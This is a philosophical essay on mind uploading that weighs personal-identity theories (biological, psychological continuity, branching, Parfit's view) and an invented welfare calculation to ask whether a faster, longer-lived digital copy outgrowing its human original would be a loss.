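# Would It Be a Loss If a Digital Person Outgrew Its Original?

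## What does it mean for a digital person to outgrow its original?

A digital person is a conscious person who runs on a computer. Nobody knows how to make one, and perhaps nobody ever will, but philosophers have used the idea for decades to test their views about survival, identity and the value of a life. The digital persons discussed here begin as copies of a particular human's mind, with the memories and character of that human, who is called the original. Such a copy could think faster, live longer and change more than its original, and people disagree about whether that would be a loss for the original.

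The neuroscientist Michael Graziano (2019), in *What happens if your mind lives for ever on the internet?*, imagines how the disagreement might begin. A customer pays a clinic a fortune to scan his brain. The scan works, but he drives home still mortal and thinks he has wasted his money. Meanwhile, a simulated version of him wakes in a virtual apartment. The simulated man also remembers paying and signing the waiver, but he thinks the price was well worth it. He explores a cleaner New York where nothing can injure him and orders a latte that doesn't taste quite right. Then he calls his old phone number. The biological man answers, at home and depressed, while the simulated man can hardly believe how good his new world is.

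One reaction to the call is that something sad has happened to the man with the ice cream. He wanted a longer and better life, he paid for it, and somebody else got it. He will grow old in the ordinary way while a man with his name and his childhood does everything he had hoped to do, until his own life looks like a lesser version of the other man's. This would hurt because, as the philosopher Eric Olson explains, the aim of uploading is for us to move into the digital realm, and creating new people there would not achieve it.

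The opposite reaction is that the outcome is simply good. The clinic took only the customer's fee, and he has as many years ahead of him as he had that morning. There is now also another person, who is delighted to be alive and would not otherwise have existed. Anyone who calls this a tragedy has to explain why a good life is bad when the digital person, rather than the customer, is living it.

Graziano draws the situation as a letter Y. The stem is the life up to the scan, and the arms are the biological and simulated lives that follow, each of which he counts as equally and legitimately the same person. Philosophers call it branching when one person's mental life continues in two or more later people. The life before the scan continues in the simulated person much as a child lives on in the adult. The biological person dies, and whatever happened to him after the scan is lost too, unless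 he goes back for another. Graziano also expects knowledge, experience and political connections to accumulate among the uploaded, so that life in a body becomes a "larval stage" that they have outgrown.

### How the copy comes about

The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes three ways of getting a mind from a brain into a computer. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze the brain, destroy it layer by layer while recording its neurons and their connections, and load the result into a model that reproduces how the neurons behave. In gradual uploading, a tiny device attaches itself to a neuron in a living brain, learns to imitate it, takes its place and moves on to the next, until all the processing runs on a computer. Non-destructive uploading copies the mind and leaves the brain intact. Ideally, a scanner would follow the activity of neurons and synapses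 from outside the skull, but Chalmers did not expect such a scanner soon.

Graziano's customer had a non-destructive upload. When someone called Dave has one, Chalmers calls the human who gets up from the table BioDave and his digital successor DigiDave.

When DigiDave first wakes, his mind may be exactly like BioDave's, but they are still two people because they are not numerically identical, which would mean being one and the same thing. Chalmers gives the example of a perfect twin. He would survive if someone killed the twin, and if someone killed him, the twin's survival would be some consolation at best. A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics argues that if two copies were each numerically identical to the person they came from, they would have to be identical to each other, and then one could not die while the other lived. The post compares the copies to the twins that form when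 an early embryo splits, which happens to roughly 1 in 200 embryos.

A digital person and its original also have separate experiences. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), which defends the possibility of conscious simulations, holds that two distinct systems with the same relevant organisation are two instances of a conscious process, just as two similar brains are not one person. BioDave's gloom and DigiDave's delight therefore belong to different subjects, though theories of identity differ on whether either is still Dave.

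We don't yet know how much the scan has to capture. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* leaves open whether a generic virtual body would be enough, or whether an emulation must reproduce the original body's biochemistry to preserve identity and memories. One argument for the generic body is that people remain themselves after losing limbs or organs, or after having a cochlea replaced by an implant. Suppose, as Graziano does, that the technology captures whatever it needs to.

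### The assumption that the copy is conscious

None of this matters unless DigiDave is conscious. From here on, we assume that he is, in the same way that Dave was, though philosophers and neuroscientists dispute this.

Chalmers accepts it because of what he thinks would happen in gradual uploading. If Dave's neurons were replaced one at a time with circuits that did exactly what the neurons did, Dave would go on behaving, and describing his experience, just as before. If his consciousness vanished at some step, one tiny component would make the difference between a full inner life and none. If it faded, Dave would at some point be half-conscious while sincerely reporting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both outcomes very hard to believe and concludes that consciousness would stay throughout, which suggests that it depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of.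 *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) takes up this argument as a common challenge to theories on which the mind is not physical. Biological theorists reject the conclusion because they hold that only living things can be conscious. Supporters of integrated information theory also reject it, because they hold that consciousness belongs to the physical causal structure of a system, whatever program it runs. Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch argue in *Consciousness* (2014) that simulating a brain would not make a computer conscious, just as simulating a star does not bend space-time around the computer. Chalmers grants that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but he thinks consciousness is more like computing, and a simulated computer is a computer. Integrated information theory does not limit consciousness to living tissue, however. *What we are is more than what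 we do* (2021) allows that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one would be conscious as we are, and denies this only of ordinary computers. On this view, a machine could match everything a person does, including talking about its own feelings, and feel nothing.

If the deniers are right, DigiDave is not conscious and has no good life to weigh against the customer's disappointment. A customer who chose destructive uploading would have paid to die. If Chalmers is right, we have to take DigiDave's welfare into account. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever their brains are made of. On that principle, running on silicon is no reason to discount DigiDave's happiness.

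### Who outgrows whom, and how

People use the word "outgrow" for different situations, and an argument that works for one can fail for another. In Graziano's story, the original lives on beside the copy, so he can phone the copy, compare their lives and be upset by the difference. This means there is someone who could complain, though it is hard to say whether the complaint would be justified.

Destructive uploading leaves no surviving original. In *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, Holden Karnofsky writes a conversation with Alice, who let a company slice up her brain and woke on a virtual mountainside with her back pain gone. Her friend insists that she is dead. Alice answers that she feared death because there would be no one like her in the world, her story would break off, and the people who care about her would lose her, and none of this has happened. If Alice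 is right, uploading left nobody behind. Her friend's view implies that the original woman died in the procedure and that nothing the copy achieves can compensate her.

A digital person can also outgrow its own earlier self, changing over the years until little of that self is left. This doesn't require a separate original, living or dead. After three centuries, DigiDave may have outgrown the DigiDave who first woke up, as an adult outgrows the child they once were. Gradual uploading leads to this situation because, if Dave survives the replacement of his neurons, there is never a second person for him to outgrow, only his earlier self.

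One way a digital person can get ahead of its original is by thinking faster. When a computer runs a mind faster than a brain would, subjective time, which is time as the digital person lives it, passes faster than calendar time. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an upload running at a thousand times human speed, so that one second outside is about 17 minutes for the upload. It watches a dropped coffee mug sink slowly to the floor while it finishes the newspaper and sends a few emails. The upload gets more thinking done in each second, which they distinguish from the racing thoughts of someone on a stimulant, whose brain probably runs at about its usual speed.

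A digital person could also outlive its original, even at an ordinary human pace, because digital people need not age or die, as Karnofsky points out in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*. The remaining way to outgrow an original is to change in abilities and values. Karnofsky expects this to be harder than changing a virtual body, because engineers could run a simulated brain without knowing how to make the person more charming. Still, running faster would make a copy change sooner. At ten times human speed, it would live forty years in the first four years after the scan. People may well care about some of these differences much more than others. A man might not mind a copy who thinks faster than he does, but be appalled by one who has stopped loving his children.

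It also matters who bears the loss. A loss for someone makes that person's own life go worse than it would have. A loss to other people falls on the friends, partners and children who no longer have the person they had. In Graziano's article, a grandmother joins Christmas dinner on a tablet, provided she still has time for her biological family. She may be having a wonderful afterlife while her grandchildren miss her. A loss to the world makes the world worse, whether or not anyone in particular is worse off. Suppose a power cut stops a new copy from ever waking. The original is no worse off and nobody misses a person they never met, but a good life never happens. Someone who regrets that for its own sake regrets a loss to the world, though many philosophers doubt that such losses exist.

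### The case of Dave

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) warns that many of our moral intuitions rest on assumptions about human nature that need not hold for digital minds. A phone call between a sad man and a happy one appeals to those intuitions, so it helps to consider a plainer case as well. The following case and all its numbers are invented.

Dave has a non-destructive scan at 40. BioDave, the original, would live another 40 years at 1 unit of welfare a year. DigiDave, the digital copy, runs ten times as fast, so he lives 400 subjective years in the same period, at 1.5 units per subjective year.

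| | Calendar years after the scan | Subjective years | Welfare per subjective year | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioDave | 40 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| DigiDave | 40 | 400 | 1.5 | 600 |

The count stops when BioDave dies at 80. DigiDave may well live on, but his lead is already large by then. Most of it comes from speed. At BioDave's level of welfare, DigiDave's 400 years would still yield 400 units, whereas 40 years of his better life at human speed would yield only 60. These figures don't measure how much he changes. His welfare might be 1.5 units a year whether he kept Dave's values or lost them all.

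If the scan instead destroys Dave's brain, there are only DigiDave's 600 units, because BioDave doesn't live to have his 40. If Dave is never scanned, he has his 40 units and DigiDave never exists. Whether we may add the two men's units together, or weigh one man's against the other's, depends on our theory of value.

The 600 also depends on measuring DigiDave's years as he experiences them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky state, but say they do not argue for, the principle that when the duration of an experience matters in itself, its subjective duration is what counts. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2023) argues against this principle in *Welfare and felt duration*. He denies that a pleasure or pain affects your welfare more merely because it feels longer, if its intensity and clock time stay the same. If we measure by clock time, DigiDave has 40 years at 1.5 units, or 60 units in all, which is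 1.5 times BioDave's total instead of 15 times.

Mogensen finds clock time more plausible than it first appears, but he is not committed to it and gives some credence to the view that neither measure matters fundamentally. When he presented the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked him to consider two identical brains that undergo the same physical events, one twice as fast as the other. The reader thought both should have equal value on any plausible theory. Mogensen replied that he had not tried to prove otherwise. He was challenging one argument for that verdict, which holds that clock time is irrelevant to experience because a formal model of computation leaves it out.

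The reader's example is a good reason to keep 400 years as a working figure, though Mogensen's doubts leave it uncertain. DigiDave could also read ten times as many books as BioDave and carry out ten times as many plans in that time. Someone who judges a life by what a person does with it can therefore count all 400 years, however long they feel.

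## Is the digital person the original or someone else?

How much Dave benefits from DigiDave's 400 years depends on whether he and DigiDave are the same person. If they are, Dave himself reads the extra books and carries out the extra plans, and the growth is his own. If DigiDave is someone else, the good fortune is another person's, and Dave has at best something like a successful twin.

With destructive uploading, Dave gives up his 40 units and gets 600 if he survives as the digital person, or nothing if he doesn't. An observer couldn't tell which had happened, because either way a digital person with Dave's memories wakes up and says that the procedure went well.

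In *From Carbon to Silicon*, Taveira (2025) describes a patient who is dying after a car crash and has two options. Doctors can scan the patient's brain and upload the mind to a supercomputer that controls a new body without a brain, or they can attempt a dangerous transplant of the living brain into such a body. Taveira defends the view that we could survive uploading, and a patient who agrees has little reason to risk the transplant. A patient who thinks the upload would be someone else should choose the transplant, however unlikely it is to succeed.

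### Two arguments that cannot both be sound

Chalmers calls it the optimistic view that Dave survives as his upload, and the pessimistic view that he doesn't. He offers an argument for each. The pessimist's argument begins with the case in which the brain survives:

1. After non-destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If he isn't Dave then, he isn't Dave after destructive uploading either.
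3. So after destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

Chalmers supports the first step by asking who should keep Dave's possessions and friends. The natural answer is BioDave, because he is Dave. The second step is plausible because in both cases the scanner reads the same information and the technicians load it into the same computer. What they then do to the original brain does not seem to affect who is in the computer.

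An optimist has to reject one of these steps. Someone might reject the second by holding that DigiDave is Dave only when there is no better candidate, but Dave's survival would then depend on what happens to a different body. Rejecting the first is difficult because BioDave has Dave's brain as well as his memories, so if DigiDave is Dave, BioDave surely is too. BioDave and DigiDave would then be the same person, even though one may be miserable while the other is happy. Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is to treat the case as fission, as if surgeons had divided a brain and given each half its own body. Dave would survive as both men without being identical to either, which makes it unclear why BioDave should keep the house.

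The first step may also seem more obvious than it is because of how people tell the story. Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, complains that the usual description is circular. In it, "you" go on looking out of the same eyes while a copy wakes up elsewhere, but calling BioDave "you" already assumes that he is Dave. DigiDave also remembers lying down for the scan. Wiley adds that neither man could be sure from his own experience which one he was. Suppose the clinic gave BioDave a virtual reality headset during the scan and woke DigiDave in a perfect simulation of the scanning room. It would seem to BioDave that he had travelled, and to DigiDave that he had stayed where he was. This is a good reply to anyone who argues from how uploading would feel, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks that BioDave is Dave because he has Dave's brain.

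The optimist's argument begins with gradual uploading. Each month, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that does the same job, and after 100 months no neurons remain.

1. Each month, the person after the operation is the same as the person before it.
2. If that holds every month, the person at the end is Dave.
3. So the person at the end is Dave.

The second step relies only on the rule of identity that if a is b and b is c, then a is c. Anyone who rejects the first step must say in which month Dave dies. If the surgeons replace one neuron at a time, there must be a single neuron whose replacement kills him, yet we all lose neurons without dying. One could answer that survival comes in degrees, so Dave dies gradually over the 100 months. Chalmers replies that our brains also replace their matter over the years, so we would have to wonder whether ordinary life is gradually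 killing us too.

He then speeds the process up. If Dave can survive it over 100 months, it is hard to see why he couldn't survive it over a few hours, minutes, or seconds. At the limit, the technicians replace the whole brain at once, which amounts to destructive uploading. DigiDave would then be Dave, and the pessimist's conclusion would be false.

Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, thinks this argument fails long before the speeding up. He thinks he could survive having 1% of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, since people survive fairly common head injuries, but it doesn't follow that he could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. Unlike Lego bricks, silicon circuits would do the work of neurons. Weir answers that this difference helps only if we already assume that whatever preserves the brain's functions preserves the person, which is what the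 argument was meant to show. He is right that a safe first operation doesn't guarantee a safe ninetieth. But Lego would visibly impair Dave long before the last operation, whereas with silicon neither he nor anyone else could notice a change in any month, so a pessimist still has to explain what went wrong and when.

Chalmers also argues that if Dave stays awake throughout, a single stream of consciousness runs from the first month to the last, which he considers an extremely strong reason to think that one person lives through it all. Weir repeats an objection by the philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider that even if there is experience at every moment, the early experience could belong to Dave and the later experience to a newcomer who has replaced him. If "a single stream" means a stream that belongs to one person, Chalmers's argument assumes its conclusion.

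The pessimist can also grant that Dave survives gradual uploading but deny that he would survive instant uploading. Chalmers considers this the better reply. A ship remains the same ship if its owners replace its planks one by one over the years, but an exact duplicate built from scratch is a new ship. Perhaps a person, too, can move from a brain to a computer only in stages.

Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, reject this. They imagine tiny devices that learn what every neuron in a brain does and then take over from all of them at once. They argue that this is equivalent to slow replacement, and also to scanning a brain and building the copy elsewhere. All the procedures could produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom, so they see no reason to call one result the original person and another a mere copy.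 But objects that match atom for atom can still have different origins. Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, points out that a perfect replica of the Rosetta Stone, made today, would still be a replica. And even if Wiley and Koene are right that the procedures are equivalent, a pessimist could conclude that they all kill the original person.

Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before destructive uploading. He would happily upload gradually if the alternative were to stay in an increasingly slow biological body.

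### What the main theories imply

Behind the two arguments is a disagreement about what makes someone the same person over time. The main theories give these verdicts on Dave:

| Theory | If the scan spares Dave's brain | If the scan destroys it |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | BioDave is Dave; DigiDave is a new person | Dave dies; DigiDave is a new person |
| Psychological continuity, with a ban on branching | Neither man is Dave, who has ceased to exist | DigiDave is Dave |
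| Closest continuer | BioDave is Dave; DigiDave is a new person | DigiDave is Dave |
| Shared stem | Two people were there all along, and each lives on | DigiDave is Dave |
| Branching identity | Both men were once Dave | DigiDave was once Dave |

Olson gives the case for the biological verdict. Transhumanists hope to use technology to free people from human limits such as ageing and death, and their "central dogma", as he calls it, is that a person could literally move from a human body into a computer. He thinks this is impossible because we are material things. A material thing can replace all its parts over time, as our bodies do, but not all at once. You can't send a dog by telegraph, however complete your description. Whether scanning kills an organism or leaves it unharmed, the organism stays where it was. The same holds if we are brains rather than whole animals, because nobody could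 truthfully say of a computer that it used to be three pounds of soft tissue.

Some transhumanists answer that a person is a pattern, which could exist first in a brain and then in a computer. Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object of this kind, in which case a person could have many instances, just as a book has many copies. Olson finds it impossible to believe that we are patterns, because patterns don't do anything. If you move chairs from a square into a circle, the chairs have a different pattern, but the square pattern hasn't become a circular one. Dave wakes up, falls asleep and changes his mind, so he is not a pattern. If he were, he could never grow, so the question of who had outgrown whom wouldn't arise.

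Most defenders of uploading rely instead on psychological continuity. An earlier and a later person are psychologically connected when they are directly linked, for example when the later one remembers the earlier one's experiences or acts on the earlier one's intentions. Psychological continuity is a chain of such connections, with each stage strongly linked to the next. The chain can connect an old woman to a childhood she has entirely forgotten. It also seems to connect Dave to DigiDave, whose memories and plans come from Dave's.

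The theory also makes BioDave identical to Dave, but one man can't be identical to two. The usual remedy is a rule against branching, by which a later person is Dave only if nobody else is continuous with him in the same way. Olson points out that under this rule a harmless scan, no worse than an MRI, would end Dave's existence as soon as someone ran the copy. For all you know, Martians are scanning your brain from afar right now, and when they run the copy, you will cease to exist and someone else will have your body and memories. We could avoid this by saying that when only one successor has the old brain, he is the original person. But the theory was supposed to show that people can survive without their brains, and Olson sees no reason why the brain should matter here, except that it saves the theory from an absurd result.

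Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory builds in this preference. It holds that Dave is whoever continues him most closely, provided the resemblance is close enough. That is BioDave if he exists, and DigiDave if he doesn't. Most people would probably give the same verdicts if they heard the two stories separately, but the verdicts are odd together. Whether DigiDave is a man of 40 or a newcomer with false memories depends on what a technician did to a brain in another room, even though that changes nothing in DigiDave's mind.

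David Lewis proposed a way for both men to survive. He thought of a person as a series of stages over time, much as a railway line is a series of stretches of track. Two lines can share a track for many miles before they diverge. In the same way, BioDave and DigiDave share all their stages until the scan, so one person never has to become two. Strangely, this implies that two people were already in Dave's chair at breakfast, only because of what a clinic would do that afternoon. Weir notes that there may be countless people where you are now who will diverge at some future time.

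Michael Cerullo and Keith Wiley defend branching identity, the view that there was one Dave and both men continue him. Wiley argues that personal identity runs only backwards in time. Memories point to the past, so we can ask any living person who they used to be, and BioDave and DigiDave can both correctly answer "Dave". He thinks the question of which one Dave will become is badly formed. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* makes a related proposal using the distinction between a type and its tokens. Beethoven's Fifth is one symphony with many performances. Similarly, Wiley thinks that just after the scan there is one type of mind with two tokens. Once the men's experiences differ, there are two types with a shared past.

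Wiley also has evidence against the argument that BioDave is the real Dave because his stream of consciousness never stopped. Neurons stop working below about 21°C, but doctors have revived patients who were much colder. One woman's brain was below 14°C and had no activity for an hour, and nobody thinks a different woman woke up. This shows that a person can survive a complete break in the stream. The case doesn't count against biological theories of identity, though, since she kept her brain throughout.

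On the branching view, Graziano's customer gets what he paid for on one branch, but on another he remembers paying and gets nothing. Wiley recommends destructive uploading to anyone who can't bear that prospect. If Olson is right, a customer who followed this advice would avoid the disappointment but die.

Wiley accepts that a relation that runs one way and links two people to one is not numerical identity, so he avoids the contradiction. He keeps the word "identity" because we are used to thinking of persons in that way. But the man on the operating table still wants to know whether he has anything to look forward to, and that is a question about the future.

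Philosophers have long disagreed about personal identity. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, describe their 2009 survey of 931 philosophers from 99 departments. Chalmers reports that 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of identity, 17% a biological view, and 12% the view that identity is a further fact beyond body and psychology. The survey did not cover uploading, but it did cover teletransportation, in which a machine destroys your body and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter. On that question, 38% leaned towards survival and 31% towards death. Supporters of the psychological view favoured survival by 67% to 22%, and supporters of the biological view favoured death by 70% to 12%. Surviving uploading also requires the new person to be conscious without a biological brain, so the 38% may well overstate how many would have expected to survive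 it.

### Parfit's division argument

Most of these writers are still responding to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit used cases of division to argue that people were asking the wrong question. Weir gives a version with computers, which we can apply to Dave. Suppose the scan destroys Dave's brain, and technicians load the result into Computer 1 and Computer 2. Both copies wake up, and each is exactly as continuous with Dave as a single copy would have been.

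They can't both be Dave, because then they would be identical to each other. It also can't be that only one of them is Dave, because neither has a better claim than the other. So it seems that neither is Dave and that Dave is gone.

Suppose that Computer 2 had failed to start. On the psychological view, the man on Computer 1 would then have been Dave, with 600 units of welfare ahead of him. Starting Computer 2 takes nothing away from the man on Computer 1, who has the same memories and prospects either way. Yet if identity is what matters, starting it is as bad for Dave as dying. He loses all 600 units, even though two people who remember being him enjoy 1,200 between them. Parfit asked, "how can a double success be a failure?"

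Parfit thought it couldn't, and concluded that identity is not what matters in survival. By "what matters" he meant whatever relation to a future person gives you reason to care about that person's life as you care about your own future. In ordinary life, the only person who stands in that relation to you is your future self, so we naturally suppose that being the same person is what counts. But when a person divides, the relation can hold without identity. Parfit proposed that the relation is psychological continuity and connectedness, which he called relation R, and Dave has it with both copies.

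A biological theorist may be unmoved, since on that view the person dies even when there is only one upload. But in Parfit's own version of the case, surgeons put each half of a brain into a different body, and both halves go on working. People do survive operations that remove half the brain, so someone who thinks that we go where our brains go faces the same puzzle when both transplants succeed.

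The argument also needs the assumption that what matters between Dave and the man on Computer 1 can't depend on what happens on Computer 2. According to Olson, none of Parfit's many critics have questioned this assumption. It rules out the suggestion that destructive uploading would give Dave everything he could want from survival while non-destructive uploading would give him nothing. It implies that if DigiDave's life is worth caring about when BioDave is dead, it is also worth caring about when BioDave is alive.

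Parfit also argued from cases of partial continuity. Weir imagines a "hemisphere upgrade" that replaces half your brain with powerful circuits. Parfit thought the question of whether the person who wakes up will be you might have no answer, even if you feel sure it must. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether England after 1066 was the same nation as before. We can describe everything that changed and everything that stayed, and then decide whether to call it the same nation. If it is also partly up to us whether to call the patient the same person, he argued, nothing important can depend on it.

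If Parfit is right, then on the morning of the scan Dave has reason to care about DigiDave's 600 units as well as BioDave's 40, even if neither of them is Dave. But Parfit thought this reason was weaker than the concern we normally feel for our own futures, and that it shrinks as the connections fade. Dave's concern for BioDave's old age weakens in the same way. The argument is about Dave before the scan. BioDave can't look forward to DigiDave's future as Dave could, because nothing BioDave thinks or feels after the scan passes into DigiDave.

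### The case for caring about identity

Some philosophers think Parfit drew the wrong lesson. Ernest Sosa, whose reply Weir reports, compares the person who values identity to someone who loves cubes but has no interest in square faces. If this person learns that a cube is simply a solid with six square faces, the sensible response is to start valuing such solids, not to stop valuing cubes. Similarly, if personal identity turns out to be psychological continuity that doesn't branch, we should value that, even if it means regarding the second computer as a disaster.

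Weir replies with an example about a different stone. Suppose you prize amethyst because you believe it magically prevents drunkenness, and then discover that it is only violet quartz. You would be right to value it less. Weir believes we prize our own survival because we take it to be something deep, and that we should likewise value it less if it turns out to be a matter of overlapping memories. But that depends on why we prize it. If you loved amethyst for its colour, the discovery gives you no reason to value it less. Similarly, people who mainly want to finish their book and see their daughter grow up may not have been counting on anything deeper than continuity.

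Mark Johnston's reply is more moderate. He holds that identity matters in ordinary life, and that we shouldn't abandon that belief because of a few outlandish cases. If you did divide, it would be reasonable to extend your concern for yourself to the people who resulted, even though they wouldn't be you. Weir objects that this doesn't help transhumanists, because their plans consist of such cases. It may help Dave somewhat, though, since on Johnston's view he can look forward to DigiDave's life almost as if it were his own, without giving up his ordinary belief that his own survival matters.

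Lewis hoped to show that if everyone who is continuous with you shares your present stage, then caring about continuity and caring about identity come to the same thing. Parfit found a case where they differ, which here would be one where Computer 2 starts up and then breaks down for good after a week. On Lewis's view, two people lay on the table before the scan, and one of them dies when Computer 2 breaks down. Someone continuous with him survives on Computer 1, so he gets what he wants if he wants continuity, but not if he wants to live himself. Lewis conceded that in such a case the most a person can reasonably want beforehand is for someone continuous with them to live on.

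Olson imagines that kidnappers are going to scan your brain without harming it, create a digital person from the scan, and torture either that person or the human being with your body. You choose which, and the pain will be equally bad either way. If uploading preserved what matters, a selfish person would be indifferent. Olson says he would much rather they tortured the digital person, and he suspects that if he were completely selfish, he wouldn't care about that person at all.

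Many people will share this reaction, and it is the best evidence that continuity of mind is not enough to make the digital person the original. But the person in the computer will remember making the choice and reasoning that the consequences would happen to somebody else, and they will happen to him. Wiley would say that we find the choice easy because we picture only what the man with the old body will see next. Olson isn't very confident, and admits that his reactions to such cases may be mistaken.

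### Weir's dilemma

These arguments are a problem for anyone who wants to be uploaded for their own sake. Weir contrasts two views of identity. On the non-reductive view, being you is a fact beyond any facts about your body and mind, and it is all or nothing. An indivisible soul is one possible explanation. On the reductive view, being you is just a matter of physical or psychological continuity, which comes in degrees.

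Transhumanists want to become posthuman, which means changing so radically that they are no longer clearly human by present standards. They usually want this for the sake of the people who would change. Nick Bostrom, for example, laments the 150,000 people who die every day without having had the chance. According to Weir, this motive makes sense only if it matters a great deal that the posthuman is really you, and Parfit's arguments suggest that it matters so much only on the non-reductive view. But when transhumanists explain how they could survive the change, they rely on the reductive view. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for instance, calls himself principally a pattern that persists in time. Their reason for wanting to become posthuman is therefore incompatible with the theory they use to explain how they would survive.

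A transhumanist could keep the reductive view and try to show that survival still matters enough. Weir has already rejected the replies of Sosa, Johnston and Lewis. He adds that even if some reply worked, it would justify only the modest concern that Parfit allowed, and few people would undergo destructive uploading for that. But Parfit's reasoning applies just as much to someone who stays in a human body. If continuity gives Dave little reason to want to be DigiDave, it also gives him little reason to want to be BioDave at 80, so the reductive view doesn't by itself favour the human future.

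Alternatively, a transhumanist could adopt the non-reductive view, on which identity is separate from all your mental and physical traits. This view is very attractive to anyone who hopes to outgrow their present self, because it sets no limit in principle on how much you could change and still be you. But you would have no way to check that the digital person is you. Your soul might move to the computer when your brain dies, but Weir sees no reason to believe it, and he thinks Chalmers's argument from gradual uploading fails to provide one. Even a superintelligent computer couldn't settle the question, because facts about souls don't follow from data about brains and behaviour. Weir remarks that religious believers are better off here, since they can rely on God to get them to the next world.

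The remaining option is to stop claiming that the digital person will be you. Bostrom suggests in passing that we can value things other than ourselves, and might be satisfied if some parts of us survive and flourish in someone who no longer counts as the same person. Weir agrees that this is coherent but doubts that many people would want it. He finds the idea of leaving digital replicas of himself to posterity unsettling, and would rather live on by having children and writing philosophy articles. His unease is a reason for him not to be scanned, but others may feel differently, and it doesn't show that the replica's life would be bad or that nobody could be glad of it.

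He also sees a problem for people who do care about continuity. If you value a future person for sharing your memories, plans and character, you should want them to change as little as possible. You would then have reason to want a digital successor, but a poor reason to want one who outgrows you.

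## How much can the digital person change before the original has no stake in it?

Weir's last point doesn't settle how much a digital successor can change before Dave no longer has a reason to want one. Dave can expect the man who wakes in the computer to be almost exactly like him, but he can't expect that to still be true after the man has lived there for 400 subjective years.

The question is simplest with destructive uploading, because it leaves a single changing life and no BioDave to compare it with. Dave has to choose between staying human, with 40 units of welfare, and uploading, which would give DigiDave 600. His prudential stake in each future is how much that future matters now to his own interests. If Parfit's division argument is right, Dave can have a prudential stake in DigiDave's future even if DigiDave is not strictly the same person.

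### A chain of selves

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, points out that psychological connectedness comes in degrees, because a person can share more or fewer memories, intentions and traits with an earlier self. Connectedness can therefore disappear while continuity, the chain of such links, remains unbroken. Suppose DigiDave wakes with 1,000 memories, plans and traits that he shares with Dave, and every 50 years he loses half of those that remain and gains new ones. At first he loses about one a month, which nobody would notice. After 400 years he has about four left, one of which might be a habit of whistling a certain tune when he is nervous. But each day he still has nearly all the memories, plans and traits he had the day before, so the chain from Dave to him never breaks.

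Parfit thinks we could describe such a life as a series of successive selves, just as historians divide one country's past into Anglo-Saxon, medieval and post-imperial England. He quotes Proust, whose narrator fears losing the friends he loves but finds it crueller still that one day he will not mind having lost them. By then he will have undergone a change that "would be in a real sense the death of ourself". Dave might feel the same about his children, able to bear the thought that DigiDave will miss them after they die but not the thought that DigiDave will one day stop missing them.

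### Time-relative interests

The philosopher Jeff McMahan sets out a "time-relative account of interests" in *Utilitarianism and Interests*. On this account, the strength of your present interest in a future good depends on how large the good will be and how strongly you are related to your future self at that time. The relations that count are psychological connections, psychological continuity, and the bare continuity of a capacity for consciousness. These usually weaken with time, so you normally have a stronger interest now in a good holiday next year than in an equally good one in thirty years.

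McMahan's main evidence comes from beliefs about death. Most people think a child's death is a far greater misfortune for the child than a fetus's death is for the fetus. This conflicts with the simple view that death is bad for someone in proportion to the good life it takes away, which implies that the worst time to die is just after you begin to exist, when you have the most to lose. McMahan explains the common belief by the fetus's lack of mental ties to the adult it would have become. For the fetus, losing that adult's life is much like never having existed.

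McMahan counts two mental states as connected only if they are states of the same functioning brain matter. On his account, someone about to be replaced by a perfect replica would have no self-interested reason to care about the replica's future. McMahan would therefore say that Dave has no stake in DigiDave from the first minute, however little DigiDave changes. Parfit did not require the same brain. Someone who agrees with Parfit on this point can still use McMahan's way of weighing future goods, as the following calculation does.

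### What DigiDave's 600 units are worth to Dave

Suppose each unit of DigiDave's welfare counts fully for Dave when DigiDave first wakes, and its weight then halves every *h* years. Suppose also that the weight of Dave's own human future fades in the same way. The example uses this exponential curve mainly because it makes the sums easy. Neither Parfit nor McMahan proposes it.

If someone lives *T* more years at *w* units of welfare a year, Dave's stake in that life is

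*w* × (*h* / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−*T*/*h*)).

The middle term is about 1.44 × *h*, which is the most years at full weight that a life can count for, however long it lasts. This maximum is about 72 years when *h* is 50 and about 14 years when *h* is 10.

| Dave's future | Years lived | *h* | Total welfare | Dave's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays human | 40 | 50 | 40 | about 31 |
| Digital, at human speed | 40 | 50 | 60 | about 46 |
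| Digital, 10 times as fast | 400 | 50 | 600 | about 108 |
| Digital, 100 times as fast | 4,000 | 50 | 6,000 | about 108 |
| Digital, 10 times as fast, changing faster | 400 | 10 | 600 | about 22 |

If DigiDave changes no faster per lived year than Dave would have, the upload is a large gain for Dave, though far smaller than the fifteenfold gain in the raw totals. Most of the gain comes from the early centuries. DigiDave's last 200 years contain half of his welfare but contribute only about 6 of the 108 units.

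If DigiDave alone changes faster, with *h* at 10, Dave does better by staying human. The two futures are equally good for Dave when DigiDave's *h* is about 14. At an *h* of 10, DigiDave would need about 2.1 units of welfare a year, instead of 1.5, to make the upload worthwhile for Dave.

The loss arises because the two men change at different rates. If Dave would also have changed quickly as a human, with an *h* of 10, his human future would count for only about 14 units and the upload would again be the better choice. DigiDave might well change faster, since he would have abilities and surroundings unlike any Dave has known. But he would also escape old age, which can take away a human's memories and character within a few years.

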